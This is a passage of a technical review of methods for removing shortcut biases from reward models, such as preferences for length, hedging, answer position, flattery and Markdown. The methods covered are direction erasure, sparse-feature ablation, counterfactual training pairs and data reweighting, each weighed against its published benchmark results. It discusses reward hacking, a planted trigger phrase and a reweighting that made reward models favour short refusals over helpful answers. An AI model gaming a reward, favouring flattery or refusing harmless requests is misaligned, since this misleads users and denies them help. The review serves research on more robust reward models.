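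| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one: before / after erasure | Wordy correct solution beats incorrect one: before / after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |

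Erasing the shortcut's direction narrowed the accuracy gap between wordy and concise solutions in every model, including the four newer ones, which penalized wordiness. In those four, accuracy rose on wordy solutions and hardly changed on concise ones, so the models could already judge the mathematics and the shortcut had been interfering. Without its preference for length, DeBERTa ranked both kinds of pair slightly less accurately than chance, so it could not judge the mathematics.

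The hedging probe compares an answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with a plain statement of the same answer. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average across four question-answering benchmarks. After erasure, the average drop was close to zero.

This erasure also made Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores for confident wording somewhat sensitive to whether the confidence was justified. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer by itself. After erasure, it preferred the direct version 70% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 50% when it could not.

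In a related experiment, erasing the confidence direction improved calibration in one reward model and worsened it in another. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the confidence that a reward model favoured correlated with its own accuracy. They then subtracted a multiple α of the confidence direction, where α = 1 is the full projection. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5, which reverses the original component instead of removing it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. A developer would have had to test each model to know which effect to expect.

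Position bias is a preference for answers listed in a particular place. The probe for multiple-choice questions has four directions, one for each place from A to D. Erasing them greatly reduced the bias in DeBERTa, where the standard deviation of accuracy on the mathematics questions across the four places fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. It had almost no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, where the standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7.

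All of these tests measure whether the score still follows the target feature. To check for wider damage, Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues tested calibration. Erasing the length direction lowered the five models' mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8% to 77.9% and DeBERTa from 26.4% to 24.2%, while the two larger Skywork models changed by at most 0.1 points.

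Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly degrade accuracy, but they tested only whether the loss is smaller than five percentage points. They chose that margin because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a correction that took the best model almost down to fifth place could pass. The observed losses are much smaller than the margin, so the damage does look minor. There is no sign of improvement either, since reward models without their length direction judged answers to a broad set of unfamiliar prompts about as well as before or slightly worse.

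### Does the erased direction carry over to new prompts?

Fein and colleagues say that their probes generalize to data unlike the examples used to build them. The clearest support comes from applying the GSM8K length probe to RewardBench 2, which reduced the rank correlation between score and length in DeBERTa from 0.61 to 0.07. The direction found in wordy arithmetic answers also captured this model's preference for long answers to other kinds of prompt.

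For the newer models, the same test is harder to interpret. These models penalized wordy mathematics, so erasing the direction raised their scores for long answers. But on RewardBench 2 their scores already rose with length, and erasure strengthened that relation, from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues count this as the intended effect. The change shows that the direction is related to length on new prompts, but not that the models were penalizing length unfairly on those prompts. AllenAI-Llama-8B also lost the most accuracy of the newer models.

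Erasing the hedging probe's direction changed which answer a reward model preferred in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty than the ones they replaced, 3.3 compared with 2.4 on a ten-point scale. So the probe had found hedging, but the ratings don't measure whether the new preferences were correct.

Best-of-N selection is a test closer to actual use. Fein and colleagues ran it with N = 64 on 512 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and 807 GSM8K questions, using answers written by a small Llama model. For AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate compares the answers chosen after erasure with those chosen before it.

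| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation of score and length within a prompt, before / after | AlpacaEval: win rate after erasure | GSM8K: accuracy of chosen answer, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% / 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% / 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% / 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% / 71.9% |
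| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% / 65.7% |

The average absolute correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and mean accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy for the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, or about two questions out of 807. These models already had almost no preference for length among the candidate solutions, so there was little for erasure to fix. On AlpacaEval, the win rates of the four newer models averaged 50.3%, because a clear loss for AllenAI-Llama-8B nearly canceled three small gains.

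The AlpacaEval results are also weaker evidence of transfer than they may appear. Fein and colleagues built new probes for this test instead of reusing the GSM8K probe. The new probes came from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts, with answers written by the same small model, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of examples matters for open-ended requests. The experiment therefore shows that a length direction carries over to new prompts of the same kind. A developer with a different mix of prompts might have to build a new probe.

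These new probes were cruder as well. Each compares the two longest of 64 answers with the two shortest, and these can differ in much more than length. The long ones might also be more complete, or they might ramble. Erasing the probe's direction could therefore remove other features that accompany length, a risk that the matched GSM8K pairs had largely avoided.

The comparison with calibration is more convincing. Fein and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which subtracts the average score at each length, to the same AlpacaEval candidates. The method reduced the correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But the average correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.12, slightly above the uncorrected models' 0.10. Calibration also lowered mean accuracy on GSM8K to 61.2%.

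### Why agreement with the user resisted erasure

The result was much worse for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and recorded whether the reward model preferred a reply that agreed with the suggestion. All five models sometimes changed which answer they ranked highest when the suggestion was added, at rates from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

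Researchers built a probe from replies that agreed and disagreed with the user, then projected its direction out of the reward model's internal representation. This removed far more useful agreement than harmful agreement. Averaged over the five models and four benchmarks, agreement with a wrong user fell from 44% to 38%, while agreement with a right user, on questions where the reward model would otherwise have chosen wrongly, fell from 51% to 27%. In one case, AllenAI-Llama-8B on the mathematics questions, erasure raised agreement with wrong users from 76% to 89% and lowered agreement with right users from 96% to 28%.

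The probe responds similarly to agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one, because in both cases the reply repeats the user's suggestion. Agreement is harmful only when that suggestion is false. A fixed projection applies the same operation to every reply, so it cannot remove only the harmful agreement unless the model represents it along a separate direction.

Fein and colleagues looked for shortcut directions by training linear classifiers on the model's hidden states. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifiers easily distinguished wordy answers from concise ones, with AUCs from 0.84 to 1.00. AUCs were lower, from 0.49 to 0.77, for distinguishing agreement with users who were wrong from agreement with users who were right. When the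 AUC is near 0.5, there is little that a linear method can selectively erase.

On this basis they divide biases into simple ones that are easy to erase linearly (length, hedging and position) and complex ones that are hard to erase this way (sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models). The results don't separate the two groups so clearly. After one round of INLP, the classifier for length still scored 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, while the classifiers for writing style, which they class as a complex bias, fell to between 0.53 and 0.62.

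Simple biases such as length may not be independent of complex ones such as sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and co-authors (2026), who found that answers exploiting length and answers exploiting sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's representation. If this is common, erasing a length direction will also change how the model scores answers that agree with the user.

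### Switching off individual features

A difference of means combines everything that separates two groups of answers into one direction. Sparse autoencoders divide the representation more finely. They are networks trained to express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and many of these features are recognizable, such as the markers for bold text. In principle, researchers can switch off the features that match a shortcut and leave the rest alone.

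Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested erasing a shortcut from ordinary classifiers in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, removed up to 50 features connected with gender, and tested it on a balanced set. Its accuracy at predicting profession improved, but how many features to remove remained an open problem.

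*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward models, targeting Markdown formatting, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for autoencoder features that were reliably more active on the formatted version. Most of the candidates were in the network's second to fourth layers. As the reward model processes an answer, SteerRM sets the ten best candidates to zero and passes the reconstructed hidden state on to the next layer. The reward model needs no retraining, and the autoencoders were already publicly available.

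Sun and colleagues tested six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the better formatting, in the normal pairs both have the same, and in the hard pairs the incorrect answer has the better formatting. They also tried a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states from every hidden state. These are averages over the six models:

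| Pairs | Original | SteerRM | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

SteerRM's accuracy rose 7.3 points on the hard pairs and fell 5.1 on the easy ones, as expected if a model relies less on formatting. The normal pairs are a better test of generalization because formatting cannot help or hurt there. Accuracy on them fell in all six models, by 1.0 point on average. Switching off the formatting features made the models harder to mislead but did not improve how well they judged content.

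Much of the bias also remained. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 42 points to 30. The remaining gap could come from formatting features outside the selected ten or from other aspects of style.

The collapse in the last column doesn't support Sun and colleagues' strong claim that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing. Their comparison method subtracts one fixed vector from every hidden state, whereas null-space projection subtracts an amount that depends on how much of the feature each state contains. At the last layer, a fixed subtraction would shift every score equally and change no rankings. In earlier layers, it pushes plain answers away from anything the network normally processes, so a collapse is not surprising. A fairer comparison would have used the procedure in *LEACE* that applies the erasure to each layer in turn.

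Setting features to zero may not be the best way to use an autoencoder either. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared ways of removing concepts from general language models. When they reduced each activation according to how strongly it indicated the concept, editing sparse features worked better than editing the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set activations to zero, as SteerRM does, editing sparse features worked better in only 19 of 40.

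Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, use sparse features to correct reward scores without erasing the features. They work with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and find features that are more active on steps with high scores but faulty logic. The corrected score is the average of the scores the model would give with the feature present and with it absent. In a linear model, this would produce the same rankings as setting the feature to zero, so any advantage over doing that depends on the non-linear layers that follow. They report higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems.

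SteerRM also worked on a reward model from a different family, based on Gemma, raising its accuracy on hard pairs from 39.1% to 44.8%. It worked on another shortcut, politeness, as well. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

Switching off features in one reward model that had been selected for another was riskier, even when both came from the same base model. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in the Skywork reward model and switched off the same features in Tulu, which is also based on Llama. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones. With features chosen for Tulu itself, accuracy on normal pairs had fallen by only 0.2 points. The two models evidently share the features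 but use them differently, and some of the features seem to help Tulu judge content.

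## Does training on counterfactual pairs teach a reward model to ignore a shortcut?

Counterfactual training gives the reward model examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts which answer is preferred, whereas erasure is applied to a model that has already learned the shortcut. A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. To make a pair that differs in length, a language model might rewrite a 100-word answer in 200 words without adding or removing information.

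### A tie or a preference

The developer then has to label the pair. One option is a tie, because the two versions have the same content. The other is a preference for the shorter version, which contradicts the shortcut. If d is the score of the long version minus the score of the short one, the two losses are

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

preference loss = −log σ(−d)

where σ turns a gap in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The tie loss is smallest when d is zero and grows in both directions. The preference loss keeps falling as the short version pulls further ahead, so it always rewards a stronger penalty on length.

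Suppose a model can see only whether an answer is the longer or the shorter of two, and the longer answer wins 60 of 100 ordinary comparisons. The best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer. Adding counterfactual pairs changes the gap as follows, with each tie counting as half a win for either side:

| Counterfactual pairs added | Gap if they are ties | Gap if the short version wins |
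|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.27 | −0.41 |

Labeling counterfactual pairs as ties shrinks the reward model's preference for length but can never reverse it. Labeling the shorter response as the winner removes the preference quickly, but too many of these labels make the model prefer short responses. A developer who uses them therefore has to know how strong the original bias is.

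Neither label is right for every pair. Padding wastes the reader's time, which favours the short version, but some readers find a fuller explanation easier to follow.

### The warning from text classification

Researchers had earlier debated this kind of training for text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and training on both largely fixed this.

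Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) got less encouraging results on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on edited data did not produce better generalization than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors change only a few of the features that matter, so a model trained on their edits can neglect other useful features and even rely more on shortcuts that the edits left in place. Similarly, if every edit that makes an answer wrong changes a number, a reward model could learn to check numbers and might get worse at noticing a missing step.

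This history suggests two checks for reward models: comparing them with a model given the same amount of additional ordinary data, and testing them on features or domains that the edits did not cover. Few reward model studies include both.

### Moving answers between prompts

The cheapest counterfactual examples reuse answers that already exist. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, moved answers between prompts. If a bold-faced answer about tax beats a plain one under a question about tax, neither should beat the other under a question about gardening. They combined each prompt with its own two answers and four answers from two other prompts, and labelled the resulting pairs by three rules:

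- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

Each example yields 14 new pairs, of which 8 have a winner and 6 are ties. The rules apply to any feature of an answer unrelated to the prompt, without specifying length or bold type, because an answer that won under its own prompt loses or ties under others.

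Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 comparisons. They kept new pairs on which this model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2, and trained a second model on the resulting 2.4 million pairs. Both models are based on Gemma-2-9B, take two answers together as input, and predict which is better. The second model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the first. Accuracy improved most on the hard chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%.

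The effect on policies was larger. With DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, compared with 48.3% for ODIN, and answers became 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from the pairs in which an off-topic answer loses.

However, the original comparisons stay in the training data, and the longer answer wins about 60% of them. Liu and colleagues balance length across the whole dataset by adding pairs in which at least one answer is off-topic. A model could fit the added pairs by checking the topic, and use length only to choose between two relevant answers, which is the choice it will face in use. The policy's shorter answers suggest that the model did not simply do this, but balancing the data does not rule it out.

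Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training answers. They then inserted the phrase at random into the candidates for best-of-N selection. The ordinary model picked answers with the phrase more often than the RRM model did, so the method can weaken a shortcut that nobody has identified. But the phrase was in the training answers, so the method moved it between prompts along with them. The experiment doesn't test features that rarely occur in those answers, which a policy may later find.

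### Rewriting answers to be better or worse

Moving answers between prompts teaches a reward model to judge relevance, but two relevant answers can still differ in accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds pairs that differ in quality. Its method, CROME, uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites a poor answer to improve one of these qualities, or a good answer to worsen one. In each pair, the better version is the preferred answer.

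These causal pairs can also teach a shortcut, because an answer with more facts is usually longer. CROME counters this with neutral pairs, which place two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. Some neutral pairs reuse the answers from a causal pair. For example, a longer, more accurate answer about tax wins under a tax question but ties under a gardening question, which should encourage the model to reward the answer's accuracy and not its length.

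Srivastava and colleagues trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite answers. These are the RewardBench results for the version that reads two answers together, based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
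| CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME's advantage over RRM is almost entirely in safety and reasoning. On hard chat, where superficial features mislead most, it is about one point ahead, and in the ordinary Bradley-Terry version it is three points behind. Part of the overall gain may therefore come from information about good answers that the causal pairs transfer from Gemini to a much smaller model. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, the average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, and that rewriter was still three times the size of the reward model.

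Another test used features absent from the training pairs. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text or code comments. CROME was more accurate than the other two models on 21 of 23 such alterations. But it lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on the altered examples, close to RRM's loss of 21.5%. Most of CROME's lead on the altered examples therefore seems to come from its higher accuracy on the originals, with a modest contribution from greater robustness.

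Every version of CROME that included neutral pairs beat the version with causal pairs alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried using ordinary paraphrases as ties, but pairing answers with unrelated questions worked better on RewardBench. They point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, whereas placing an answer under a new question requires no rewriting.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized model, the error in estimating what each quality is worth grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so a developer doesn't need to list them. This result is harder to apply because the proof assumes that editing a quality leaves every spurious feature unchanged. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that real edits do change these features, which is why they need the neutral pairs.

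### Adding the shortcut to the losing answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used preference labels and also measured what people wanted. They studied five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 test pairs, each with one version that had more of the feature and one that had less. Three people voted on which version was better, and the researchers recorded how often four reward models disagreed with the majority.

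The training pairs started as comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer, and the other answer remained the preferred one. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, and some also used 250 ordinary pairs.

All five corrections made the models choose the version with the feature less often. Some of those changes brought a model into line with people and others moved it away. The middle columns of this table follow by arithmetic from the published changes in the other two, and all figures are net changes per 100 test pairs:

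| Feature | Fewer choices of the version with the feature | Changes towards people's choice | Changes away from it | Change in disagreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 10.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 25.8 | 21.4 | 4.4 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | 7.9 | 2.1 | 5.8 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | 29.8 | 26.2 | 3.6 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

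The overall rate can mislead, as it does for length. People preferred the longer version in 34% of pairs, and the reward models did in 60%. Training lowered the models' rate to about 45%, which closed more than half of the gap. But the models' disagreement with people hardly fell, because nearly two in five of the changes were on pairs where people had also preferred the longer version.

For structure and sycophancy there was no excess preference to remove. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattering answers less often. A label that always penalizes the feature could only push them too far, and Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves describe these results as overcorrection. (Their printed instruction for removing list formatting is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a slip in the appendix, but if they used it, the structure result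 means little.)

Training on counterfactual pairs clearly succeeded only for jargon and vagueness. But the paper's authors supplied the human judgements for vagueness themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language research.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each corrected model on the feature it had been trained against and on RewardBench, where the average score barely changed. Training on the pooled pairs for length, jargon and vagueness brought all three rates closer to people's and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. So the models resisted the target features better but did not get better at judging other answers. The published results don't show whether a model trained only against jargon came to favor vague answers more.

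### When the model no longer prefers length but cannot judge quality

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used a more elaborate method that targets only length. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers at other lengths with the same content, and scored all the answers with a reference reward model. For example, the reward model might prefer a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefer B once GPT-4o-mini has cut A to B's length. If the preference flipped in more than half of the rewritten versions of a comparison, they attributed the original preference to length and added the flipped pairs to the training data with B as the winner. About 47% of the comparisons met this criterion.

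They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content, for a total of 412,286 training pairs. The equal-length pairs should stop the model from learning only to prefer short answers.

The labels on the flipped pairs rest on the assumption that any preference between answers of equal length reflects content. The reference model may also give higher scores for a confident tone or neat formatting. If so, some of the new labels favor answers with those features, and the corrected model learns to reward them.

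Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. The reversed-shortcut test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer:

| Reward model | People preferred the much shorter answer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |

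The result in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. Guessing would also score 50% on RewardBench and about 25% on RewardBench 2, where one answer in four is right. The original model scored 71.8% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and 33.4% on safety, but after the correction it scored within three points of 50% in every category. Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance, but this model performed poorly to begin with. Similarly, the DeBERTa model in Fein and colleagues' experiments could not judge mathematics once it lost its preference for length.

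The policy results are much better than expected from these scores. On AlpacaEval, a policy trained with the corrected model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the original. Its raw win rate was also higher (32.6% compared with 28.5%), although its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain this, because ODIN's policy wrote slightly shorter answers and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%. Perhaps the corrected model rewards some kind of quality that the benchmarks don't measure, or something else the judge favors.

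### How a rewriter can teach a new shortcut

All of these methods except RRM depend on a language model to change one thing at a time, and it often changes several. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original answer about the benefits of exercise mentions cardiovascular health, muscles and stress in one plain sentence. The lengthened version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so it is also more specific and has more jargon.

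Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for a unit of length and 0.4 for a unit of specific detail, and the rewriter adds one unit of each. The model scores the longer version 0.9 points higher. If the pair is labeled a tie, training pushes that gap towards zero without distinguishing between the two features. If it lowers both weights equally, they end at 0.05 for length and −0.05 for detail. This nearly removes the preference for length, as intended, but the model now slightly penalizes specific answers. A test that used the same rewriter would still show complete success, because the two weights cancel out.

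The rewriter's own style can also become a shortcut. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected answer, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting style. The test pairs would not reveal this. For each pair, GPT-4o adds the feature to an answer and then rewrites the result to remove it, and the test compares these two rewrites. This is a sensible way to isolate the feature because both versions have the rewriter's style, but it also means that a penalty on that style would cancel out. The stable RewardBench score suggests that any such penalty did little damage on ordinary answers.

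Filters can remove some faulty rewrites, but those they miss can lead a reward model to rely on another feature. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to check that length edits preserved the content, and it rejected fewer than 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini rarely changed the content, or the classifier missed many of the edits that did.

### Finding the features before correcting them

The feature-specific corrections above start from a list that researchers drew up. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model, the explainer, to look for the features. Given two answers, the explainer proposes a feature that could explain why a reward model scored one higher. To check the proposal, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if these edits raise the first answer's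 score and lower the second's. Further training makes the explainer produce more proposals like the ones that pass.

He and colleagues derived six suspect features from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished language, repeating the user's circumstances, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then inserted such features into rejected answers, much as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. The list still reflected some earlier assumptions, because the explainer's initial training included Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

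He and colleagues also ran the control that Huang, Liu and Bowman's result calls for. They fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data and compared accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to several kinds of misleading answer:

| Reward model | Original | Equal amount of ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
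| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

For RM-Mistral-7B, training on ordinary data accounts for 6.0 of the 8.5 points gained. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like the effect of counterfactual training. The other studies compare their corrected models mainly with the original model or with other corrections, so some of their gains may also come from more training.

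The remaining 2.5 points were spread unevenly across categories. On superficial tricks and style, the categories closest to the six inserted features, the targeted version of RM-Mistral-7B did slightly worse than the version trained on ordinary data. But it was ahead by 5 points on broken reasoning, 5 on off-topic answers and 6 on sycophancy. This is some evidence of transfer beyond the edited features. Broken reasoning is the clearest case, since none of the six features is a reasoning error. Sycophancy is less clear, because one of the features, repeating the user's circumstances, is close to flattery.

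On JudgeBench, a test of general ability to judge answers, training on the targeted pairs changed the three models' scores by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points. The models became harder to fool but not consistently better at judging difficult answers. The features also overlap. In He and colleagues' examples, five of the six rewrites are longer than the original answer, so training against these features partly trains against length.

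### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

A developer can avoid the rewriter altogether, because ordinary preference data already contain pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer won. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give such pairs more influence. They begin with a trained reward model and sample many slightly altered copies of its weights. For each copy, they record the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. If the copies that fit a particular pair well also tend to do well on the hard part, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard part. The estimate is

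susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues then choose a target, such as a higher loss on the easy part and a lower one on the hard part, and solve for the smallest change in the weights of the pairs that should achieve it. About 5% of the 74,508 training pairs receive a negative weight, and the method reverses their original labels by swapping the winner and the loser.

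They retrained a Gemma-2-9B reward model from the start on the reweighted data, with these average results over five runs:

| Training data | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Target set for three difficulty levels | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Target set for difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

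Accuracy rose on the hard pairs and fell on the easy ones, as it did with Sun and colleagues' feature editing. Accuracy on the style-matched normal pairs changed by −1.5 and +0.6 points. The retrained models relied less on style but were about as good as before at judging content.

These results are not an independent test of generalization. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to define the weights, so improvement on its hard pairs is close to improvement on the training target. RewardBench 2 has separate prompts, but they consulted it when they chose the target and the strength of the correction, and accuracy on it still fell.

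The evidence that the weights transfer between models is better. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. The weights also do more than penalize length. The correlation between a pair's weight and its difference in word count was only −0.23, and reweighting pairs by length alone did far worse.

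The largest failure was on harmless questions that a model should answer but might refuse. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy pairs, and from 92.2% to 75.4% even on pairs whose answers matched in style. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer is a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further training experiment. In those pairs, the longer answer is preferred because it helps the user.

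## What is lost when the removed feature also carries information about quality?

Wang and colleagues' reweighting did most of its damage on pairs in which a helpful answer beats a short refusal. These pairs are an extreme case of a common pattern, since longer answers are often better because they contain more of what the user needs. Because length tends to accompany the content that makes an answer good, a correction that removes everything length can predict also removes information about quality.

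*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates two kinds of shortcut in text classification. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it. A negation word such as "not" does not by itself show whether one sentence contradicts another, but a classifier that ignores it will often be wrong. Removing necessary features like this from the representation significantly hurt performance. Length is somewhere in between, because people can judge an answer without counting its words, but answers with more content are usually longer.

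### How much of the preference for length is a preference for content?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They studied GPT-4, rather than a trained reward model, as a judge of answers to AlpacaEval's 805 requests. They assumed that perceived quality is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measured it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer could not be predicted from the request.

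GPT-4's ordinary answers served as the reference, so an ordinary answer wins 50% of the time by definition. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, but answers written in response to a request for detail did better. GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding word count, although the repetition test was easy because the defect is so obvious.

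People also voted on some of the answers. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate, the adjusted measure that served as the main policy result for calibration, bias fitting and RRM:

| What GPT-4 was asked to write | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| A detailed answer | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
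| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three rows, length control moved the result away from people's votes. When the same model gave concise and detailed answers, length control shrank the gap between them from 50 points to 19, while the gap in people's votes was 51. The policy gains in earlier sections may therefore somewhat overstate the benefit of methods that shorten answers. But people may themselves overvalue length, so matching their votes doesn't prove that a measure is better.

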